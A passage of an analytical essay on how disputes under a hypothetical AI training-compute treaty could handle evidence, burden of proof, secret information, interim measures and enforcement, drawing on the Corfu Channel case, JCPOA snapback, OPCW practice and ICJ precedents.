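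Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court held that a state's control over its waters does not prove that it knows everything that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control often keeps the injured state from getting direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

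Some of the evidence came from Albania's own conduct. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. After the sweep it protested strongly about the British ships but did not complain that someone had mined its waters. It neither warned other shipping nor opened an investigation.

The rest of the evidence came from the Court's experts, who were naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. The judges did not find their first report entirely conclusive, so the Court sent them to the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, they tested whether Albanian lookouts could have seen the minelayers. From a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post, they could hear a blacked-out motor ship at 1,800 metres and see it at up to about 1,900 metres. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres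 from the shore. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying.

By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible because it had known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. Judge Milovan Zoričić objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that lookouts might have seen the minelayers pass without realising what they were doing. These are fair criticisms of the night test. Albania's conduct after the sweep is harder to explain, though Zoričić also thought it unwise to infer much from the behaviour of an inexperienced new government.

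### The orders that Britain withheld

Albania claimed that the British squadron had come to intimidate it. A British commander's report on Albania's coastal defences mentioned a set of orders called XCU, and the Court asked to see them. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

Under Article 49 of its Statute, the Court may request documents and take formal note of a refusal, but the article does not specify what should follow. The judges drew no adverse inference, saying the refusal could not lead them to any conclusion different from the one the events supported. The ships had kept their guns in the normal position and had not fired even after two of them struck mines. The Court held, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

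The British government later released the orders. Carty (2004), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, shows from the official files that ministers and their lawyers withheld the orders because they feared losing the case, although they told the Court the reason was security. The orders treated the passage as a naval operation, with targets chosen in advance in case Albania opened fire. The Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, at first recommended disclosure because a refusal might look worse than the documents. In October 1948 he wrote of the "disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence". The Admiralty argued that it would be safer to let the judges infer Britain's intentions from what the ships had done.

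The orders might not have changed the result. As Carty points out, the Court accepted that Britain could lawfully send ships through the channel to test Albania's reaction. But the judges had no way to tell a real secret from an embarrassing one, since no neutral person had read the orders. British officials had discussed releasing them with the sensitive passages removed. The Court might have resisted a redacted version, because it had told both governments during the hearings that it would accept a document only in its original and complete form. If states expect a case to involve secret evidence, their special agreement should therefore say whether they may black out parts of it.

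Britain defended the sweep as a way to secure the mines before someone removed them. The Court unanimously rejected this defence, partly because only the most powerful states could use such a right to collect evidence. It still relied on the mines, without discussing whether to exclude them because Britain had obtained them unlawfully. If A's agents broke into B's data centre to copy the logs, A would be breaking the law, but the tribunal might still consider the logs.

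### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides which state loses if the evidence leaves the question open.

| Where the burden lies | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accuser | A | B need not reveal secrets to answer a rumour | B gains if it destroys or withholds its logs |
| On the accused | B | B has a strong reason to keep good records | B cannot prove that it has no hidden site, and A can demand secrets simply by making an accusation |
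| On the accuser until it proves a defined indicator, then on the accused | A before that point, B after it | A must show something specific before B has to disclose anything | B may learn how to stay just below the indicator |

In the Corfu Channel case, the burden of proof stayed on Britain, but the International Court of Justice added that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory. The state cannot simply answer that it knows nothing, and may have to describe its own inquiries "up to a certain point". So a treaty can require an accused state to explain itself without making it prove its innocence.

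Nuclear safeguards come close to placing the burden of proof on the accused, since the IAEA's Board can act when the Agency merely cannot verify that no material has gone missing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that an AI treaty could similarly presume a breach if a state refuses to cooperate with verification.

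For A and B, a burden that shifts after a defined indicator seems the fairest of the three. A should be able to prove the indicator without revealing its sources, and few innocent sites should trigger it. For example, A might have to show that B's data centre drew enough power to run its chips at full load for ten days when B had declared no training run. B would then have to show what the chips were doing. The burden should shift only for that site and those ten days. A should still have to prove any claim that B has a secret second site.

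### How much one alarm proves

An indicator can also be wrong. The figures in the following example are all invented.

Suppose that 5 per cent of data centres like B's are breaking the treaty, and that a test detects 90 per cent of breaches but also raises an alarm at 5 per cent of innocent sites. An alarm then makes a breach about 49 per cent likely, though many people would conclude that the figure is about 90 per cent.

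Out of 2,000 such sites, 100 are in breach and 1,900 are not. The test raises an alarm at 90 of the guilty sites and 95 of the innocent ones, so the chance that a site with an alarm is in breach is:

90 ÷ (90 + 95) = 49 per cent

An independent second test with the same error rates then checks those 185 sites. It raises an alarm at 81 of the 90 sites in breach and about five of the 95 compliant ones, so a site that raises both alarms has about a 94 per cent chance of being in breach.

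The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which statisticians call the prior:

| Prior chance of a breach | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

A and B would argue about the prior. A might start at 50 per cent because of intelligence it will not share, while B insists on 1 per cent. The tribunal should not adopt A's figure without seeing the reasons for it. It also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as it would if A's suspicion came from the power readings that set off the alarm.

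A test can also help to clear B. Of the 1,815 sites with no alarm, only ten, or about 0.6 per cent, are in breach. But that result applies only to sites the test checked, which would not include a hidden data centre because it has no sensors.

#### Why two tests may count as one

The jump from 49 to 94 per cent requires the two tests to make their mistakes independently. Suppose both tests use the same power meter at each site, and bad calibration caused 76 of the 95 false alarms. The second test will repeat all 76. Even if it wrongly raises an alarm at only one of the other 19 innocent sites, both tests will have flagged 81 guilty sites and 77 innocent ones. The chance of a breach at a site flagged by both is then about 51 per cent, barely higher than the 49 per cent after the first alarm.

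Two laboratories that analyse the same copy of B's logs do not produce fully independent results, and neither do two intelligence agencies that rely on one informant. Shared sources also weaken a finding of innocence, since B could falsify the results of both tests by tampering with one meter. Before the tribunal combines two results, it should ask where the data for each came from and what single fault could have affected both. A power reading and an interview with a technician are more likely to be independent than two calculations from the same reading.

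### How sure the tribunal should be

The standard of proof can vary with the consequences of the decision. If a tribunal wrongly sends inspectors to a data centre, B loses some time and privacy. If it wrongly declares a serious breach, other states may impose sanctions on B or stop complying with the treaty.

A simple rule expresses this. Suppose that acting against an innocent state does harm F, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M. If the chance of a breach is p, acting does less expected harm than not acting when:

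p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, p has to exceed 50 per cent. If wrongly acting is three times as harmful, it has to exceed 75 per cent. The ratios in this table are also invented:

| Consequence | F compared with M | Probability required | One alarm (49%) | Two alarms (94%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B must give an explanation | 1 to 9 | 10% | Enough | Enough |
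| Inspectors visit the site | 1 to 3 | 25% | Enough | Enough |
| The tribunal declares a breach and orders B to correct it | 3 to 1 | 75% | Not enough | Enough |
| Other states may suspend their duties towards B | 19 to 1 | 95% | Not enough | Just short |

A tribunal would state its standards of proof in words rather than percentages, such as "reasonable grounds" for an inspection and "clear and convincing evidence" for a breach. The OPCW (2019), the chemical weapons inspectorate, has a similar stepped standard for leaks of confidential information. Its director-general must open an investigation if specific facts support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules. He can restrict a staff member's duties only if there is a *prima facie* case, meaning evidence that would persuade a reasonable decision-maker if true. A finding that a leak occurred comes only in the final report.

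The Corfu judgment suggests that a graver charge needs stronger proof. That protects B's reputation, but a graver breach is also more dangerous to miss. If B trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, M is very large and the formula gives a lower standard. A treaty can address both concerns by setting a low standard for precautions that B can later reverse and a high one for condemning B. Governments and newspapers may treat an inspection as a verdict, so the decision to send inspectors should state which standard the evidence met.

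### Ways to disclose less

#### Managed access and confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection through managed access, which it negotiates with the inspectors. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, or let inspectors see only a number of rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds full access to part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation there.

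B could similarly cover the screens at a data centre and let inspectors count the racks, read the power meters and choose a few chips at random for testing. Managed access works less well for software, because the information that proves what the chips did may be the secret itself.

The inspectorate also has to protect what it learns. Under the OPCW policy, staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and a state receives at least thirty days' notice before a staff member gains access to information about its territory. Outside experts must sign secrecy agreements. When a state needs another's confidential information to settle a dispute, the director-general normally has to get the agreement of the state that the information concerns or that supplied it. States must still routinely receive the data they need to be assured that others are complying, but beyond that,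 an accused state can often keep its accuser from seeing the details.

If a state believes someone has leaked its secrets, the dispute may go to the Confidentiality Commission. According to the OPCW, this body has twenty members who serve in a personal capacity and come from fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry and data security. It can hear a dispute between a state and the organisation over a breach of confidentiality, a confidentiality dispute that two states choose to bring, or a case referred by the conference of the parties. It does not decide whether a state has made chemical weapons. The commission cannot undo a leak, but it may make inspections easier to accept because it gives states that fear industrial espionage somewhere to complain.

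#### Closed sessions and cleared experts

A tribunal can hold closed sessions, which exclude the public and the press. That is enough if B worries only about its commercial rivals. But both states attend these sessions, so B cannot use them to hide its training methods from A, nor can A use them to hide an informant from B.

A and B could instead appoint a security-cleared expert whom both accept. The expert would read B's logs at the data centre, take no copies and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as "Did this run exceed 10²⁶ FLOP?" Another expert could examine A's intelligence on similar terms. Both sides should see each expert's instructions and method beforehand, since neither will see the other's data.

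Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If A could keep asking whether B's run exceeded some new figure, each answer could halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The special agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

#### Technical checks for AI

Baker and colleagues look for ways to check AI models, data and code without letting inspectors copy them. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

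| Layer | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
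| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Someone must make and install the sensors, and probably provide separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without detection |
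| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other states cannot easily check it |

The technical layers could disclose very little, since trusted equipment could analyse the data on site and report only whether it matched B's declaration. But Baker and colleagues wrote when many of these devices did not exist or had not been tested thoroughly, and they expected that a determined state could evade the chip-based and external devices until researchers made substantial progress. States would need relatively little preparation to introduce the three layers that rely on people, though how well these would work is unclear.

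Their proposals also cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and B's thirty-day run on a thousand chips falls below that scale. The six layers may not be independent tests. If the network taps and the power sensors both send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, a fault in those computers could produce matching errors in both results. A treaty that relies on several layers should specify separate equipment for each.

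### When a refusal should count against a state

These methods also affect how much a tribunal can infer from a state's refusal to produce evidence. In the Corfu case, Britain could argue that producing its orders would reveal secrets. That excuse would have been weaker if the Court had offered to let one neutral naval officer read the orders in private.

The invented figures show how much such an offer matters. Of the 185 sites with one alarm, 90 are guilty and 95 innocent. Suppose the tribunal asks for unrestricted access to the logs, and 90 per cent of guilty states refuse, as do half of the innocent ones, because they have real secrets to protect. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach from 49 to 63 per cent. If the tribunal instead offers a protected method, and only 10 per cent of innocent states still refuse while guilty states refuse as often as before, a refusal raises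 it to about 90 per cent. Better protection for B's secrets therefore also makes B's refusal stronger evidence of a breach.

A special agreement could allow an adverse inference only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The tribunal asked for a specific record that B has, or had a duty to keep.
2. It offered B at least one way to show the record without revealing more than the answer required.
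3. B refused, and did not show that the protection was inadequate.

The tribunal should infer no more than the withheld record would have shown. If B withholds the logs for March, the tribunal may assume that they show heavy use in March, but not that B has another data centre. Likewise, if A refuses to let even a cleared expert examine its intelligence, the tribunal should give that intelligence no weight.

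### Evidence the accused state cannot see

B may object that it cannot answer evidence it has not seen. Kovacic's testimony shows why this objection is serious. Four days of questioning in open court showed which parts of his story he had witnessed and which he had heard from others. If the judges had read his statement in secret, with nobody to question him, they might have believed all of it. The Court also had reservations about documents from Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the case. It admitted them but did not rely on them. A tribunal should be at least as careful with a secret report from a friendly intelligence service.

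A cleared lawyer could examine the secret evidence on B's behalf, as special advocates do in some national security cases in Britain and Canada. The lawyer could test whether the evidence is consistent and whether the source had a reason to lie. But if B does not know that A has a photograph, B cannot tell the lawyer that it shows the wrong building.

A could also give B a summary that leaves out the source. For example, A might tell B that it has evidence of a run at a named site between 3 and 20 March, but not whether the evidence came from a satellite or an employee. B can then look for evidence that the run didn't happen, such as records of a power cut during those weeks. Sometimes even the summary would identify the source, for instance if only four people knew the dates.

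Another reply is that B accepted the procedure when it signed the special agreement. Its consent makes the procedure lawful but does not make the evidence more reliable.

The safest rule would let secret evidence start an inquiry but never decide it. A cleared expert could confirm that A has reasonable grounds, and the tribunal could then send inspectors to collect evidence that both states can examine. The naval experts worked this way at Corfu, where specialists from both sides attended the tests and both governments could comment on the reports. But inspectors may find nothing if the run ended months ago and B has deleted the logs. If B had no duty to keep them, the tribunal would have to answer "not established", even if A's secret evidence was true.

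## Deadlines, interim measures and consequences

Good rules on evidence will not help A much if B deletes its logs before a tribunal can ask for them. Speed therefore matters, but most of the cases described so far were slow. The table shows the time from the first request or agreement to the decision.

| Case | Request or agreement | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank inquiry | November 1904 | February 1905 | 3 months |
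| Abyei | July 2008 | July 2009 | 1 year |
| Eritrea–Ethiopia boundary | December 2000 | April 2002 | 1 year 4 months |
| Corfu Channel | May 1947 | April 1949 | 1 year 11 months |
| Baglihar | January 2005 | February 2007 | 2 years 1 month |
| Marshall Islands against Britain | April 2014 | October 2016, on jurisdiction only | 2 years 5 months |
| Trail Smelter | April 1935 | March 1941 | 5 years 11 months |
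| Croatia and Slovenia | November 2009 | June 2017 | 7 years 8 months |
| Kishenganga and Ratle (neutral expert) | October 2016 | July 2027, expected | 10 years 9 months |

Deliberation accounts for only part of the time these disputes take. The deadlines in the arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia did not start to run for two years, and the World Bank took six years to appoint the expert for Kishenganga and Ratle. Arbitrators can work faster when both governments want an answer. In 1978 the United States and France disagreed about whether Pan Am could switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and a tribunal decided the case about five months after they signed the agreement to arbitrate.

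Even the Dogger Bank admirals took longer than B's thirty-day training run. The technology also changes while a case is being decided. If the computation needed to train an equally good model falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then by the end of a case as long as the Marshall Islands case, B could train one in a month on about 70 chips instead of 1,000, few enough to fit in one shipping container. The estimate may not hold for that long. It also leaves out improvements in chips and in the tools around a model, which would make the delay even more harmful.

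Some questions can wait a year or two. A lasting interpretation of "training run" is useful even if it comes late, and a tribunal can take its time over whether a finished run broke the treaty, provided that somebody has secured the records. It must decide quickly whether a run may continue, whether B may move its chips or publish a model's weights, and whether the logs must be preserved. Findings about what a model can do also go out of date quickly, because a new harness may change the result.

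### The Iran nuclear deal, day by day

The best-known attempt to put short deadlines on a compliance dispute is in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015. In it, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and provided for the end of earlier UN sanctions. Together, the two texts set this timetable:

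| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant refers its complaint to the Joint Commission, in which all participants sit. The Commission has 15 days. |
| 15 | Any participant can refer the matter to the foreign ministers, who also have 15 days. Alongside this step or instead of it, the accuser or the accused can ask for an Advisory Board of three members, which gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days. |
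| 30 | The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the Board's opinion. |
| 35 | If the accuser is still dissatisfied and considers the matter "significant non-performance", it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. |
| 45 | If no member of the Council has proposed a resolution to continue the relief, the Council's president must propose one. |
| 65 | If the Council has not adopted such a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. |

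*A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (Hickey, 2020) gives the same minimum of 65 days. The Commission and the ministers can extend their deadlines only by consensus, so the accused state cannot gain time on its own. The accuser can stop the process by telling the Council before the last day that the issue is resolved.

No neutral body had to find that Iran had broken the deal. The accuser decided for itself whether the breach was significant and was free to ignore the Advisory Board. Iran could also bring complaints, but a notification from Iran would have restored the sanctions against it, so its only useful remedy was to stop carrying out its own commitments.

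#### How the veto changed sides

Normally the states that want sanctions need a Security Council resolution, so one permanent member can protect the accused with a veto.

Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions the default. Under this procedure, which became known as snapback, states that wanted to keep the sanctions relief needed a new resolution, and any permanent member could veto it. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) calls this a "reverse veto". According to an interview on Just Security, an American law and policy site, the negotiators feared that a permanent member would otherwise veto new sanctions if Iran broke its commitments.

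#### August and September 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. On 28 August 2025 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany (the E3) notified the Council of significant non-performance. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), the three countries' UN envoys, circulated the ministers' letter as *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. According to the letter, Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300. About 409 kilograms of this was enriched to 60 per cent, a level for which the ministers saw no credible civilian use.

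The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about the uranium and returned to negotiations. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft that would have continued the sanctions relief. The UN recorded four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, one of them by South Korea, which held the presidency that month. Russia and China instead proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to the UN. Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto. In the E3's view, the sanctions returned on 28 September.

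#### Was the notification valid?

Russia's main objection is that the E3 skipped the earlier steps. In a *Letter dated 29 August 2025*, the Russian diplomat Polyanskiy (2025) passed on his government's statement that the Joint Commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint. The E3 reply that they referred the complaint in January 2020, that the participants agreed to allow more time, and that the Commission met on 26 February 2020 as a follow-up. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the discussion indefinitely on 4 February.

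Sedehi agrees with Russia that the Commission was never convened, but the E3 quote the chair's statement from the February meeting, which recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's commitments. So a meeting took place, but it is hard to tell whether it was part of the dispute procedure, because the open-ended extension left nobody able to say when the first stage had ended.

Britain argued that the earlier steps did not matter, because paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notification. That is the natural reading of the paragraph alone. Sedehi points out that the deal is annexed to the resolution, and that the E3 themselves had once objected that Iran cut its commitments without exhausting the procedure. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* offers the possible answer that a step should count as complete if the other side frustrates good-faith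 efforts to take it.

Iran, Russia and China also argued that the E3 had broken the deal by going along with American sanctions and so could not rely on it. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) made a similar argument against the United States' attempt to use snapback in 2020. But the United States had left the deal, while the E3 were still participants. Sedehi adds that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to treat a claimant's misconduct as a reason to dismiss its claims at an early stage.

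The E3 seem to have the better legal case, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because the text of paragraph 11 is so short. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, 51 days after the E3's letter, so they no longer had time to start again from day 0. The negotiators had named nobody to decide whether a notification was valid, so each government had to decide for itself.

#### Two versions of the law

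The dispute over the notification continued more than a year later. The E3 (2025) maintain that the procedure was "duly completed" and that the sanctions bind every state. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the resolution expired on schedule and that the sanctions ended with it. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran repeated this position in a letter dated 2 December 2026.

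Snapback could restore the sanctions in law without a vote, but it could not make the Council's committee enforce them. The committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block even its agenda. In 2026 they rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee had no chair and could not work. Two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

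The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* calls the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China have vetoes. The Council met on 27 October, after both states voted against discussing the matter. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Council that Iran still had not given the access needed to verify about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to* (2026) reports that his inspectors were then working only at the Bushehr power plant.

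Some of this had causes other than snapback. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the E3's letter. Further attacks followed in the war that began in February 2026.

An AI treaty could use a similar default. For example, if B's access to imported chips depended on compliance, that access could lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council voted to continue it. B's allies could not use a veto to preserve it. But the treaty should give a tribunal a few days to decide whether A had followed the procedure, and every extension should have an end date. The treaty should also let the monitors keep working without a new vote.

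### Interim measures

A court can act much faster when it only has to hold the position until its final decision. The International Court of Justice normally checks five things before it orders interim measures:

1. It appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction.
2. The right that the applicant wants to protect is at least plausible.
3. The measure would protect that right.
4. Without it, the applicant risks harm that a final judgment could not repair.
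5. The risk is urgent, meaning that the harm could occur before the final judgment.

The International Court of Justice can order interim measures before it decides who is right. In May 1973 Australia asked it to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Six weeks later the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australian territory, but left open whether such fallout was unlawful. In 1999 the Court took only a day to order the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him that evening. The Court held in 2001 that such orders are binding, which had been uncertain.

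In a dispute about a training run, a tribunal could choose from several measures:

| Measure | What it protects | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all logs, code and saved versions of the model | Evidence of the FLOP count and of where the model came from | Storage space |
| Lodge a digital fingerprint of those files with the tribunal | Proof that nobody has altered them since | Very little, as the fingerprint does not reveal the contents |
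| Put tamper-evident seals on the racks | The chip count | B needs an inspector present for repairs |
| Keep the weights on one named server | The tribunal's power to decide what happens to the model | A delayed product |
| Pause the run | The treaty's limit | Idle chips and a later model |

The first two measures should be almost automatic. Deleting logs is a clear case of irreparable harm, and an innocent state loses little by keeping them. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it cannot show that the logs were accurate when B lodged them.

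#### When to pause a run

With a thousand H100s at 50 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier example, B would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on the 24th day. If A finds out and files on the tenth day, the tribunal has about thirteen days to act before then. The six weeks the Court took in the French case would be too long.

States often appoint a tribunal only after a dispute begins, so there may not yet be one to order interim measures. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if an arbitral tribunal does not exist yet and the parties cannot agree within two weeks on who should hear the request, the standing International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order measures. It did so in November 2013 after Russia arrested the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise and its crew, a month after the Netherlands asked for their release. A compute treaty would need something quicker, such as an emergency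 judge whom the parties appoint in advance.

B loses money and time if it is wrongly paused. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour per chip, leaving a thousand chips idle for fourteen days costs about 670,000 dollars. B can usually restart from the last saved version, so it need not lose the work already done. It might lose customers or its lead over a competitor, which is harder to price. An order should name the training job rather than the whole site, because other chips there may be serving hospitals or banks.

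If the tribunal wrongly refuses to order a pause, B's chips perform another 6 × 10²³ operations in those fourteen days, and B may finish the model. The tribunal can later order B to delete it but cannot know whether every copy is gone. For a dangerous model, the harm could be far greater than the rent, so a fairly modest chance of a breach would justify a short pause.

This reasoning weakens the longer the pause lasts. Ninety days would cost over four million dollars in idle chips alone, and a state that could obtain such orders on weak evidence might use them to hold back a rival. The first pause should therefore expire after about two weeks, and each renewal should require stronger evidence. The tribunal could also make A deposit money to compensate B if the claim fails. In the Arctic Sunrise case, the Netherlands had to provide a 3.6 million euro bank guarantee before Russia was required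 to release the ship.

A pause also has to last long enough for the final decision to be useful. The order limiting India's concrete work at Ratle, for instance, runs until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision. If the tribunal cannot quickly decide about a training run, B should at least be able to resume it under supervision, with a cap on further FLOP.

### If a state refuses to appear

The International Court of Justice can decide a case within its jurisdiction even if one of the states does not appear. Under Article 53 of the Court's Statute, the other state may ask for a decision in its favour, but the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. So the absent state does not lose automatically, though an absent defendant in a domestic court might.

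Albania took part in the main stage of the Corfu Channel case but not in the stage that set compensation. The Court asked two Dutch naval experts to check Britain's figures, then awarded 843,947 pounds in December 1949. A tribunal could have an independent engineer check A's FLOP estimate in the same way.

That works less well if B has taken the logs with it. The tribunal may draw an inference from the missing logs, under the conditions discussed earlier, but it still has to test A's case without an opponent. Absent states often make their arguments by letter, as India did in the Indus case. Judges usually read these letters. Doing so is sensible when the aim is a correct decision, but it also gives the absent state some of the benefits of appearing without having to answer questions.

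### If a state does not comply

#### Countermeasures

A state injured by a breach may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is allowed because it presses the other state to comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main limits in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights.

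Suspending a promised delivery of chips to B could meet these conditions, but if A did a forbidden training run of its own, that probably could not. The run would break A's duty to the other parties as well as to B, and A could not undo what it had learned.

The Commission's rules also give B a reason to take part in the case. A must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and a tribunal with binding powers is dealing with the dispute, but it may resume them if B does not follow the procedure in good faith. If the breach was a run that finished months ago, B can therefore gain some protection by appearing.

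#### The Security Council

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The article does not cover awards by arbitral tribunals, and the Council is not obliged to act. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. When Nicaragua asked the Council in October to call for compliance, eleven members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

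#### Suspending a treaty's benefits

The parties can avoid that veto if the treaty itself provides for consequences. After Syria's use of chemical weapons, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended several of its membership rights and recommended limits on trade in listed chemicals. Both decisions needed only a majority, as Nonproliferation E-Learning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* explains. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into the attacks, and a majority of the parties responded by creating a new investigation team inside the OPCW.

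The penalties did not bring Syria back into compliance while Bashar al-Assad ruled. The interim government after him announced in 2025 that it would eliminate what remained of the chemical weapons programme, but the change of government is a more likely reason than Syria losing its vote at the OPCW. The power to suspend benefits that a state needs, such as chips or electricity equipment, would give the other parties more influence over it, but a mistaken suspension would also do more damage.

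Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Croatia invoked against Slovenia, offers a harsher option. If a material breach of a multilateral treaty radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapons programme could under a disarmament treaty, each innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself. If all of them did so after one illegal training run by B, everyone would be free to train. A treaty that withdraws specific benefits from B alone is safer.

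### Can a ruling matter without enforcement?

A ruling can still change what other governments do. They may be unsure whether to believe A, and a reasoned ruling gives them grounds to cut off supplies to B or refuse to host its next project. It may also give B's own officials an argument for changing course.

The clearest evidence on reputational pressure comes from outside arms control. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information and public participation, private citizens can bring complaints before a committee of independent experts. The public had brought 183 cases by 2021. The committee cannot impose penalties, but Revill and colleagues report that the system has led to many changes in government and industry policy, which they attribute partly to reputational pressure. They also warn that domestic politics and rivalry between states can weaken such pressure.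 It may have less effect in arms control, because a government hiding a military programme has more at stake than one refusing access to a planning file.

Rulings have sometimes had a late effect even against stronger resistance. Albania agreed in 1992 to pay two million dollars over the Corfu mines, as part of a settlement in which Britain agreed to the release of Albanian gold. Russia at first ignored the order to release the Arctic Sunrise, but its own courts and parliament freed the crew within weeks, and in 2019 it paid the Netherlands 2.7 million euros. In both cases the ruling gave the two governments a fixed claim to negotiate over once relations or interests had changed. A late settlement is useful for compensation, but it would not help against a model that B is about to publish.

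The opposite argument is that a state facing an unwelcome ruling may leave the system. France stayed away from the case on its nuclear tests, kept testing and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974. In October 1985, the United States announced that it was ending its acceptance, after the Court had decided it could hear Nicaragua's claim. Croatia left its arbitration before the award. Before sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, warned that Iran might leave the NPT.

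These examples show a real risk, but most of these states left a court or tribunal rather than the underlying rules. France moved its tests underground after 1974. The Court held that French officials' public promises to stop atmospheric testing were binding, and it closed the case. Its earlier order had not stopped the tests, and it is hard to know how much the case contributed to the promises, since France also faced protests across the Pacific. Still, Australia got most of what it wanted, even though France never appeared before the Court.

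Treaties can make a sudden exit less useful by requiring notice. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case in April 1984, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states from its acceptance of jurisdiction, with immediate effect. The Court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. For A and B, a similar notice period should keep B's duties in force long enough for a tribunal to secure the evidence and decide a claim that A has already made, although B could still ignore the result.

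## Dispute clauses in draft AI agreements

A and B are invented because no treaty yet limits the size of training runs. Governments have agreed on much less: a dispute article in a human rights treaty on AI, and a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. Neither is a verification regime. The more detailed dispute clauses are in drafts that no government has adopted.

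### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no compute threshold or inspectors, and it does not cover national defence. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention's interpretation or application must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, which can include help from the conference of the parties. A could demand talks with B under this article, but could not take B to court without B's consent.

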